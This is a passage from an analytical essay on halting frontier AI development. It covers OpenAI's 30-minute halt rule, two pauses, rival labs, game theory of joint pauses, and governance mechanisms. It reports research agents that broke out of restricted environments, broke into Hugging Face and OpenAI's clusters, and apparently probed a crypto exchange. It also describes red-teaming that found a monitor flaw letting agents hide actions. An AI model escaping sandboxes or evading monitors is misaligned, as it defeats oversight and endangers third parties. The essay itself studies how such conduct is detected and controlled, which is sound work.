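In August OpenAI also adopted a standing rule for halting individual pieces of work. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

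Karnofsky's grey zone is a problem because a developer that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous tends to continue. The 30-minute rule reverses this burden of proof, since staff should stop unless they can tell that it is safe to go on. The rule is practical for OpenAI because the halt covers a single run or test, which can restart if the alarm turns out to be false. A similar rule for the whole company would be far more disruptive and would put managers under much more pressure to declare an alert false.

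The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitoring extends to any use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, although this varies widely between tasks.

A dangerous run could last an hour after detection even if everyone follows the rule, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to investigate. That would have been fast enough for the July attack, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that estimate after studying the attack and improving its detectors for the behaviour involved, so the system may be slower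 to notice something unfamiliar.

The rule is also an expectation for staff, and OpenAI's August posts do not describe any penalty for ignoring it. In those posts, OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. It eventually wants a system that shuts down runs automatically in severe cases.

### The second pause

The new arrangements failed within five weeks. On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was testing on an information search got past network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. (KSL gives the date as 2 September, but the other accounts say the 20th.) According to TechSpot, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

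The attempted shutdown suggests that this alert was in the most serious class. If so, staff should have paused the run about two hours sooner. The 30-minute rule covers cases where automation is missing or fails. Staff who acknowledge an alert may assume that the automated system has already stopped the run, so the rule would be safer if it also required them to check that it has.

Detection took 15 minutes in September, compared with nearly eight weeks between the first unauthorised access and the alarm that led OpenAI to discover the attack in the earlier case. The known harm in September was slight, and the trigger was closer to a near miss than to the break-in that preceded the first pause. There may have been another incident that weekend. Kahn reports that Transluce, an AI research organisation, had found signs of an OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20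 September. OpenAI had not responded to that claim.

OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. It covered training, evaluations and running the most capable models with tools. OpenAI employee Micah Carroll wrote that all running of those models "remains stopped", so part of the halt had probably begun earlier. The company said it would restart once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing. It would not resume the model involved and planned to train a better-aligned replacement. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI also expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

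During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training. On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the new offline environments.

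OpenAI announced the halt promptly but disclosed the restart 22 days after it happened. The delay may have been harmless here, but it would be a serious flaw in a halt meant to reassure competitors. A rival that had slowed down in response would have kept waiting for three weeks while OpenAI trained.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face; for Astra, tests that could not exclude Critical hacking ability | A research model's unauthorised internet access |
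| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What stopped | Riskier model use in research clusters; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run; Astra work below the new standard | Training, evaluations and tool use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Customer products, as far as the reports show |
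| Resumption condition | New security controls, reviewed task by task; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further adversarial testing |
| Known cost | An estimated $4 million to $15 million in computing for the investigation; unpriced delays; continuing monitoring costs | No published figure; one abandoned training run |
| Outside check | Reviews of the attack and of the old monitoring; no known approval of the restart | No known approval of the restart |

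### What outsiders checked

Outsiders examined what went wrong in July more closely than they examined the repairs. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI confirm its account of the attack. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate review in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee tested the monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the instructions given to its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They produced a 61-page internal report on how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable the monitoring.

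METR and Redwood had unusual access for outsiders, but they studied the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was making at the time. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. BNN Bloomberg reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes by late October. The 30-minute rule depends on this monitoring because people can respond only to alerts they receive.

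### What rivals did meanwhile

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had escaped restricted environments during internal testing. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

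Anthropic's halt came later and was narrower. On 9 October, after finding the false tip to the Philadelphia police, it announced a suspension of live internet access for its internal evaluations. The suspension did not stop training or withdraw any model from customers.

By October, both companies had decided to keep some of their unfinished models off the internet, Anthropic during evaluations and OpenAI during frontier training. This kind of halt is fairly easy for a developer to adopt, but testing a model only offline reveals less about how it will behave on the live websites where customers will use it. Some failures may therefore first appear after release.

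In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui. OpenAI's own pauses did not depend on rivals pausing too. They were too short to test the fear that led Anthropic to drop its promise in February, because a competitor that kept training during the first pause gained about two weeks.

### Were the pauses a real test?

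The pause was arguably bearable for OpenAI, which restarted the expensive work and had a new flagship model on sale by early September. Outside experts told Fortune that the pause cost an estimated $4 million to $15 million. That leaves out idle chips and delayed research, but it is small beside the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop. Monitoring may be the larger commitment, because OpenAI has to pay for it every day. In an undated post on long-running models, OpenAI also describes pausing internal use of a new model after several incidents and rebuilding the safeguards.

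The second pause was also useful because one of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a data compression tool built into popular web software, and the tool's developers have released corrected versions. OpenAI also stopped more of its work in September than in July, although the September incident was much less harmful. A company concerned only with its reputation might have stopped less work and called the chatbot episode minor.

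But OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to stop in July. The agents had also attacked its own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Any company would try to remove an intruder from its computers, whatever it thought about risks to others. By September OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation and pressure from lawmakers to slow down, so carrying on as before might have harmed the company more than pausing.

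The pauses are stronger evidence of OpenAI's commitment if a less committed developer would have been unlikely to make them. Suppose an observer thought in June that there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would accept a costly pause if safety required it. Suppose also that a developer willing to do so would certainly have made the two short pauses. If an unwilling developer would have made them 90% of the time, the observer should now raise the estimate to only 53%. If an unwilling developer would have made them half the time, the estimate should rise to 67%.

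The figure of nine in ten seems about right for the July halt in the research clusters, because OpenAI was protecting itself. The training pauses are somewhat better evidence, since a less careful company might have patched the faults while training continued. Even so, a developer can absorb two weeks in an ordinary schedule, and OpenAI could end either pause whenever it was satisfied.

The hold on the largest run is potentially the best evidence, because it delayed the work most likely to produce a more capable model and had no fixed end. It is hard to judge from outside how much the hold hurt OpenAI, which was short of computing power for paying customers in September and may have freed some chips for them by not starting the run. The hold would be much stronger evidence if it had lasted for months while a competitor moved ahead, or if OpenAI had published beforehand what evidence of alignment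 it would need before starting the run.

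## Should a developer bind itself to stop when its rivals may not?

A developer can reasonably bind itself to halts of a few weeks whatever its rivals do, because it would lose little by stopping alone for that long. It should make longer halts depend on its rivals accepting the same obligation. A developer that stops alone for a year may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Since everyone can foresee this, few people would believe a promise to stop alone for that long.

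### The case for deciding in advance

When a developer chooses its trigger early, nobody knows which model will meet it, who will have led the project or how much customers would pay for that model. By the time a worrying test result arrives, the company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model and told customers when to expect it. An employee who wants a halt then has to persuade colleagues to shelve a year of their work, but if the company has already promised to stop, the employee only has to show that the model meets the trigger.

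A promise also gives safety work a deadline. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls this a forcing function and credits Anthropic's old policy with one partial success, the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Staff, many of whom had other priorities, had to fit the filters into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions, and get the partners that also sell access to Claude to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes the filters would have been weaker without a public goal that the leadership supported.

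Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that someone could still get around any model's safeguards with about ten hours of work, though he had not studied the question for long. A deadline helps only if the developer has promised the right work, and this one had a more mixed effect on security. Staff concentrated on limiting how much data could leave the company's network, which makes a model's weights harder to steal, and Karnofsky worries that they neglected duller measures that protect against many kinds of attack.

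The third argument is that a halt would show the world that the danger is real. A company that gives up revenue is more believable than one that only publishes a warning, because it would be unlikely to give up revenue over a danger it didn't believe in. Williams and Freund think that a pause by Anthropic could have prompted governments and rivals to act together. There is a little evidence for this. After Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute.

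Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics instead saw the same decision, and the company's later call for the option of a pause, as business strategy. Karnofsky expects a lone pause to look like a false alarm and says it would probably help rivals raise money and recruit. A long and expensive pause would be harder to dismiss as marketing, but people could accept that the company was sincere and still think it was wrong.

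### Why a sensible promise becomes hard to keep

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one when made but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977 with the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better choice, and people build because they foresee this.

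A shutdown promise can fail in the same way. Suppose that promising to halt brings a developer $1 billion today, because cautious researchers want to work there and regulators leave it alone. The trigger has a 20% chance of occurring. If it does, halting will cost the company $5 billion in lost business and save it $2 billion by avoiding an accident, for a net loss of $3 billion. The expected loss is 20% of that, or $0.6 billion, so the promise is worth making even if the company always keeps it.

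On the day the trigger occurs, however, the company already has its $1 billion. Keeping the promise now means losing $3 billion, so a company that cares only about money will keep it only if breaking it would cost more. Outsiders who foresee this will not trust the promise, so the company will not get the $1 billion. The company itself would therefore benefit from a way to make the promise expensive to break.

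Anthropic made its promise in 2023, when it was a much smaller company. By June 2026, according to Scientific American, investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion, so a long halt would have put far more money at risk. Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Unlike Odysseus, Anthropic could free itself by amending its policy.

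Karnofsky answers that amending it was far from easy. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. A process that slow would probably stop a chief executive from dropping the promise in a bad week, but it does not stop a company that can see a costly trigger approaching a year or two ahead. When METR proposed such policies, it warned that voluntary commitments would be insufficient to contain the risks, and described them as a first step.

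### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 of its policy made this argument and added that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy in use in August repeated both points. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, concedes that one company could pause immediately but predicts that this would mainly change who is in front.

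OpenAI also argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The claim about safety research is weaker than it looks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a company that paused could do useful research for a long time on the models it already has. That research would become less relevant only as rivals' models came to differ from its own.

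A company that pauses might lose influence sooner. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes careful practices attractive to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in them. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that leading also speeds up the field.

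Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is thereby running two races and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current safety practices are far from adequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. This matters for Anthropic's argument because the company with the largest lead is in the best position to give up some of it, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged in September that Anthropic was winning.

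### Triggers that nobody wants to find

Karnofsky's other objection would apply even if every rival behaved well. Anthropic's old policy was generally understood to require protection against theft by hostile states once models reached the next thresholds for weapons and automated research. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that the highest level of security is currently unattainable.

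An impossible deadline doesn't make people work harder. Karnofsky describes teams choosing between long shots that would probably waste resources and ordinary improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for his personal record than when he aims for the world record. The pressure described earlier, to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, also applied to judgements about safeguards, since staff could avoid a halt by concluding that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

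His alternative is a set of ambitious but achievable goals with milder consequences. If staff miss one, the company is embarrassed, its leaders are annoyed and performance reviews reflect the failure. He argues that most of the old policy's force came from consequences like these, and that staff can assess risks more honestly when an unwelcome answer does not force the company to stop.

Karnofsky is persuasive about impossible deadlines, but less so about honesty. Any rule with a severe consequence tempts people to misreport. Tax law creates the same temptation, and governments respond by auditing people rather than making tax voluntary. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let an outsider decide whether the trigger had occurred. Karnofsky explains that this is hard because the reviewer would need access to secret details and no ties to the company. Anthropic's employees mix socially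 with many of the people qualified to do the work, and may become large donors to those people's organisations.

Removing the consequence of crossing a threshold also removes a moment when everyone has to take notice. Chris Painter of METR warned that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

### What it costs to withdraw a promise

Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic in February 2026. It could keep its promise and pause, but it would then fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, but this would reward it for arguing that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because it is honest.

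In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise, but argues that a good reason for breaking a promise does not spare a company the consequences. People had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and its employees had rebuked outsiders who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, adds that Anthropic had used the policy to recruit cautious staff and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation.

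Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that the first version and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He also saw some value in the failure, because companies had tried precise if-then rules voluntarily and found them hard to write years ahead, before any government had put a bad version into law.

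The withdrawal does not seem to have cost Anthropic much money, since the funding round at close to $1 trillion came within about four months. But it made Anthropic's later promises less credible. Mowshowitz now treats the company's policies as statements of intent, and expects the episode to make agreements between companies, or with governments, harder to reach. A rival considering a pause in return for Anthropic's promise to do the same has less reason to believe that promise.

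A company could rebuild some trust by making promises that are easy enough to keep. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending on safety goals, and requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain level. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whatever other companies did. This access would help outsiders check whether Anthropic had stopped, though it does not oblige the company to stop.

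### A game with two developers

A simple game shows when a unilateral promise is useful. Two developers each decide whether to pause or continue, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for the developer choosing the row, counting its profits, its influence and its fear of an accident.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
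| **Developer pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer continues** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Both developers prefer pausing together (3 each) to racing (1 each). Everything depends on what a developer gets by continuing while its rival pauses.

Suppose first that a developer gets 4 if it continues while its rival pauses. It would get only 3 by pausing too, so continuing is better. If the rival continues, the developer gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing, so continuing is better again. Each developer therefore continues whatever it expects the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by pausing.

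Now suppose that continuing alone brings only 2, perhaps because the developer fears that its own model will cause a disaster. Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 3*p* on average, and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Pausing is better if 3*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each developer will pause if it is confident enough that the other will.

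A promise works differently in the two cases.

| What one developer promises | A lone continuer gets 4 | A lone continuer gets 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both continue and get 1 | Both pause or both continue, depending on what they expect |
| To pause whatever the rival does | The rival continues; the promiser gets 0 | The rival pauses; both get 3 |
| To pause if the rival is bound to pause too | The rival accepts; both get 3 | The rival accepts; both get 3 |

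In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise to stop lets the rival take the lead. A conditional promise removes the rival's chance to get 4 by continuing alone. If the rival refuses to bind itself, the first developer will continue too and both will get 1. If it accepts, both will get 3. The first developer risks nothing by making the offer, since it has to pause only if the rival is bound.

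The commitment must be enforceable, however, because once both developers have accepted, each could still raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by secretly continuing. The penalty for cheating must therefore be worth more than 1 if cheating is always caught, and more than 4 if inspectors would catch only a quarter of cheats. A developer cannot create such a penalty by itself.

A developer that does not know which game it is in can still estimate whether an unconditional promise to stop is worthwhile. If both developers would otherwise continue, it gets a certain payoff of 1 without the promise. With the promise, it gets 3 if the rival follows and 0 if it does not, so the promise is worth making if the chance that the rival follows is above one third. More rivals make that threshold harder to reach. If there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of following, the chance that all of them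 do is only 41%.

### Which case are the developers in?

Many people at these companies say they want a joint pause. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei wants any such pause to be global and to include China. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, have asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that one company could slow down without regulation.

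These statements suggest that the developers prefer pausing together to racing, but developers have that preference in both versions of the game. A developer in the prisoner's dilemma would also say that it would pause if others did, because it wants them to pause.

Anthropic gives better evidence when it describes the incentive to cheat on a joint pause as enormous, since whoever continues could take the lead. This is the case in which continuing alone has a payoff of 4. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and notes that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI.

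The companies' conduct is consistent with this but does not prove it. In 2023 an open letter asked all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none paused, and that none could be confident the others would follow if it did. Developers with so little confidence in one another would also continue in an assurance game.

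Karnofsky thinks the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity instead of a warning. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also see it that way. His point is stronger if these companies would rather race than pause together, perhaps because they expect to win or think the danger is imaginary. They would then refuse even a conditional promise. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Elon Musk would never slow down, yet Karpf reports that Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan for slowing AI development. Neither man risked anything by what he said, so neither statement is strong evidence of what Musk would do.

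Whether a developer should bind itself probably depends on how long the halt would last. A rival that continues during a two-week pause gains two weeks, which may not be worth much if customers and lawmakers are already worried about an incident. A rival that continues for a year while AI is automating AI research could gain a lead that nobody can close. Short halts are therefore closer to the assurance game, in which a developer can usefully go first, and long halts are closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

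### Should a safety-minded developer close altogether?

Some people want a leading developer to go further and shut down now, announcing that it cannot make powerful AI safe and refuses to be responsible for the result. They argue that governments could hardly ignore such a statement from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that it would challenge rivals who say they would be more careful if others were. They do not expect it to produce a joint slowdown by itself. They also ask why a company that cannot slow down under today's competition expects to manage it later, when the danger is greater.

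They respond to the objection that closure would end the company's safety research by saying it could instead work only on safety and international coordination until its money ran out. It could study existing models and negotiate access to its rivals' newer ones. Habryka similarly thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models and campaign for a pause, though not because its old policy required it to.

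Closure is an unconditional promise that the developer cannot take back, so it is a more convincing signal than a pause. But a closed company has nothing left to offer a rival in exchange for stopping. Its researchers could join competitors, and the owners of its rented chips would look for other customers. A developer that stopped training for three months and moved its staff to safety work would send a weaker signal, but it could extend the halt if others joined and resume if they did not. That seems the better first step unless the company's existence is doing more harm than good, as many advocates of closure believe.

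Their challenge to people who answer "not yet" is harder to dismiss. They ask under what conditions the company should stop, and how anyone would know that those conditions had been met. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic ever concludes that it cannot build AI safely, but he answers neither question because his promise includes no test. Karnofsky has an answer, but only in a private document about the future circumstances in which he believes a lone pause could be right. He will not turn it into a commitment because so much depends on the political situation and on what evidence would persuade people.

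That is a good reason not to write a complete list of conditions, but a company could still publish one or two that would each be sufficient for it to stop. For example, a developer might promise to stop training more capable models for up to three months if its outside evaluators found that a model had disabled its own monitoring and the company could not explain why within 60 days. The evaluators would answer the question "how would you know?", and the time limit would limit the harm from a mistake. The company would keep its discretion in every other case.

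### Investors, public benefit status and staff

Company law leaves directors some room to order a halt. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations registered in Delaware. Delaware law requires the directors of such a corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Courts will generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, its directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

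Shareholders can still sue directors for failing to balance these interests. In an unlisted public benefit corporation, those who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which would be about $20 billion worth at Anthropic's valuation in June. Once a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. The suit might well fail, but listing greatly increases the number of people who can bring one.

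The commercial pressure is probably stronger than the legal pressure. Karpf points out that Anthropic called for a slower pace while preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Shareholders who pay for that kind of growth will not welcome a year without new models. A developer that is serious about halting should therefore describe its triggers in the documents it gives investors before they buy. The share price would then reflect the chance of a halt, and shareholders could not easily claim that it surprised them.

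Cash is less of a problem in a halt that covers only training, because customers keep paying for existing models. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support such a pause. The company would use the time to add the missing protections, while its partners kept access to models that had already passed their safety tests. A halt that also withdrew models from customers would need much larger reserves, since the company would still owe salaries and rent on its chips.

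Employees need useful work during a pause, or they will press for an early restart or leave for a rival that is still training. Many can move to safety and security work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, starting in April 2026. Others have skills that are harder to reassign, and if they spend the pause preparing the next training run, the company may make up much of the lost time once it restarts. A commitment could specify which teams will move, which experiments may use the idle chips, and whether preparation for the next model must also stop.

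## Who could make a halt binding?

Only a government can force a frontier developer to stop, and only several governments together can keep the work from moving to another country. Developers, employees and outside supervisors could arrange a halt sooner, but it would bind only the companies or people who had agreed to it. As of December 2026, the European Commission has the strongest power in force. It can take a model off the European market but has little power over training in California.

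A halt can fail because the people who see the danger have no authority to stop the work. For example, OpenAI's first warning in May never reached the managers who handled the July outage. A halt can also fail because the work continues at a rival or in a data centre abroad.

| Who would impose the halt | Who detects the trigger | Who orders the halt | Who verifies it | Position in December 2026 |
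|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers together | Each developer, or an auditor they share | Each developer, or the auditor | Rivals, or the auditor | Proposal |
| Employees | Each researcher | Researchers, by walking out in large enough numbers | Colleagues | Proposal |
| A supervisor under contract | The supervisor, working inside the company | The supervisor | The supervisor | Anthropic has evaluators inside, without a power to stop work |
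| European Commission | Its own staff and a panel of scientists | The Commission | The Commission | In force since August |
| US Department of Homeland Security | The developer, which must report incidents | The department | The department | Bill in committee |
| States, by treaty | Public AI safety institutes | The states | Inspectors | Proposal |

### Developers acting together

GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme in five steps.

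1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, restricts access to similar models already in service, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds protections.
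5. Work restarts once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

The companies' own frameworks contain versions of every step except the third, which depends on a definition of "similar" that the proposal does not give. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, the scheme would have required Anthropic and Google DeepMind to decide whether their own models were similar enough to Astra that they had to stop, and both would have had a strong commercial reason to decide they were not.

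The scheme has four versions. In the first, which is voluntary, developers publish their test results and rely on public pressure to make each other pause. In the second, they sign a contract, watch one another for breaches and pay penalties if they break it. In the third, a single auditor tests everyone's models, tells the other developers when one fails and decides when work may restart. In the fourth, the law requires all this and a regulator enforces it.

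*Coordinated Pausing* recommends legal requirements eventually but describes the shared auditor as close to the best balance between what would help and what developers might accept. That seems right, because the auditor would see the danger and have the authority to call a halt. It would also be harder to manipulate. If developers tested themselves, one that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, or the leader might want to do so to hold back its rivals.

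The auditor's authority would still come from a contract, and a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. The proposal suggests large penalties tied to revenue. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the loss caused by the breach, so they might not enforce one big enough to deter a frontier developer.

Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's main treaty restrict anticompetitive agreements between rivals, and a joint promise to withhold products looks like one. A good motive may not help. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

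The proposal offers several ways to lower the legal risk. Each developer could make its promise without discussing it with the others, and the auditor could pass on test results so that rivals never speak to each other. The scheme should not limit prices or output in ways that let its members profit, and members should not retaliate against companies that stay out. But a developer that cannot discuss pausing with its rivals has less assurance that they will pause.

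A government could remove the antitrust risk of a joint halt by approving the agreement between developers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate, with protection from antitrust suits. In his September essay, Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and will need government support. Even an approved agreement would not bind a developer that refused to sign it.

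### Employees who walk out

Under a proposal from May 2026, individual researchers would pledge to stop working on making AI more capable once enough of their colleagues at every leading developer had made the same pledge. The stoppage would last a set number of months, during which they could take leave or work only on safety. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the company or the people. The proposal does not specify how long the stoppage would last or how many pledges would be needed, and would begin with a survey of what researchers might accept. One inspiration was an agreement among biologists not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

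The pledge addresses the problem that a researcher who resigns alone changes little. It would also give power to some of the people best placed to notice a danger. However, the trigger is a count of signatures. An alarming test result at one company would stop nothing unless it led more people to sign, and the last signature needed might arrive when nothing had gone wrong. Researchers could fix this by pledging to walk out if outside evaluators reported a specified danger and enough colleagues had signed.

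Employers might dismiss staff who walked out, and foreign staff on H-1B visas generally have 60 days to find another sponsor after losing a job. US labour law protects many strikes over working conditions, but it might not protect a strike over risks to the public. The organisers would also have to verify where each participant worked without the employer learning who was taking part.

A walkout at the most careful companies could let others take the lead. In May 2026 the best model scored 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, while the best models from Meta and xAI scored 155 and 154. At roughly 14 points of progress a year, those two companies were about five months behind, so a year-long stoppage would need their staff too. Ideally, under the proposal, researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek in China would also join, though the state might punish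 them. Walkouts will also become less effective as AI does more of the research, because the chips and models would keep running.

Employees have given much more support to a milder request. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on an open letter in July that already had signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, but its signatories do not promise to stop work. It says that industry and governments may need the option to buy time, and that the world lacks the tools to use it.

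The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They could already order or strongly influence a halt at their own companies, so they want assurance that other companies would halt too. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The letter is weak evidence that its signatories would join a walkout, since an employee risks little by signing something the chief executive has also signed.

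### An outsider with the right to say stop

Without waiting for a new law, a company could sign a contract giving an outsider the power to halt its work. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisory team inside each developer, with the same access as employees. The team would have the authority to stop the developer from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a restricted environment.

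All the participating companies would pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the supervisors, so that no developer paid its own. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive. Supervisors could impose a short emergency halt, which only the independent body could extend, and the developer would have a right to a fast appeal.

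Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has introduced and OpenAI has promised. Such evaluators may see everything and still be unable to stop a dangerous run. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model, can order a bank to stop selling a product or paying dividends. But a regulator may not use all the powers it has. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Under the proposal, each company would therefore show that someone has used or tested its stop under independent observation, or admit that nobody has.

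The stops on training and release would take effect only when a set number of developers had signed, to avoid penalising the company that goes first. Until then, the paper asks companies to publish who can stop which activities and, for each new model, how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap between the two times would be a warning that checks were falling behind, although a long check can still be a poor one. Each company would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

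Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a developer facing a halt that might set its work back by years could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to a country the contract does not reach. They suggest that investors, insurers, customers and cloud companies make supervision a condition of doing business. Cloud companies have the most direct leverage because they can turn off the computers, but enforcing a long halt would put some of their own income at risk. Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a contract can hold only willing companies and that lasting control needs legislation.

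### What the European Commission can already do

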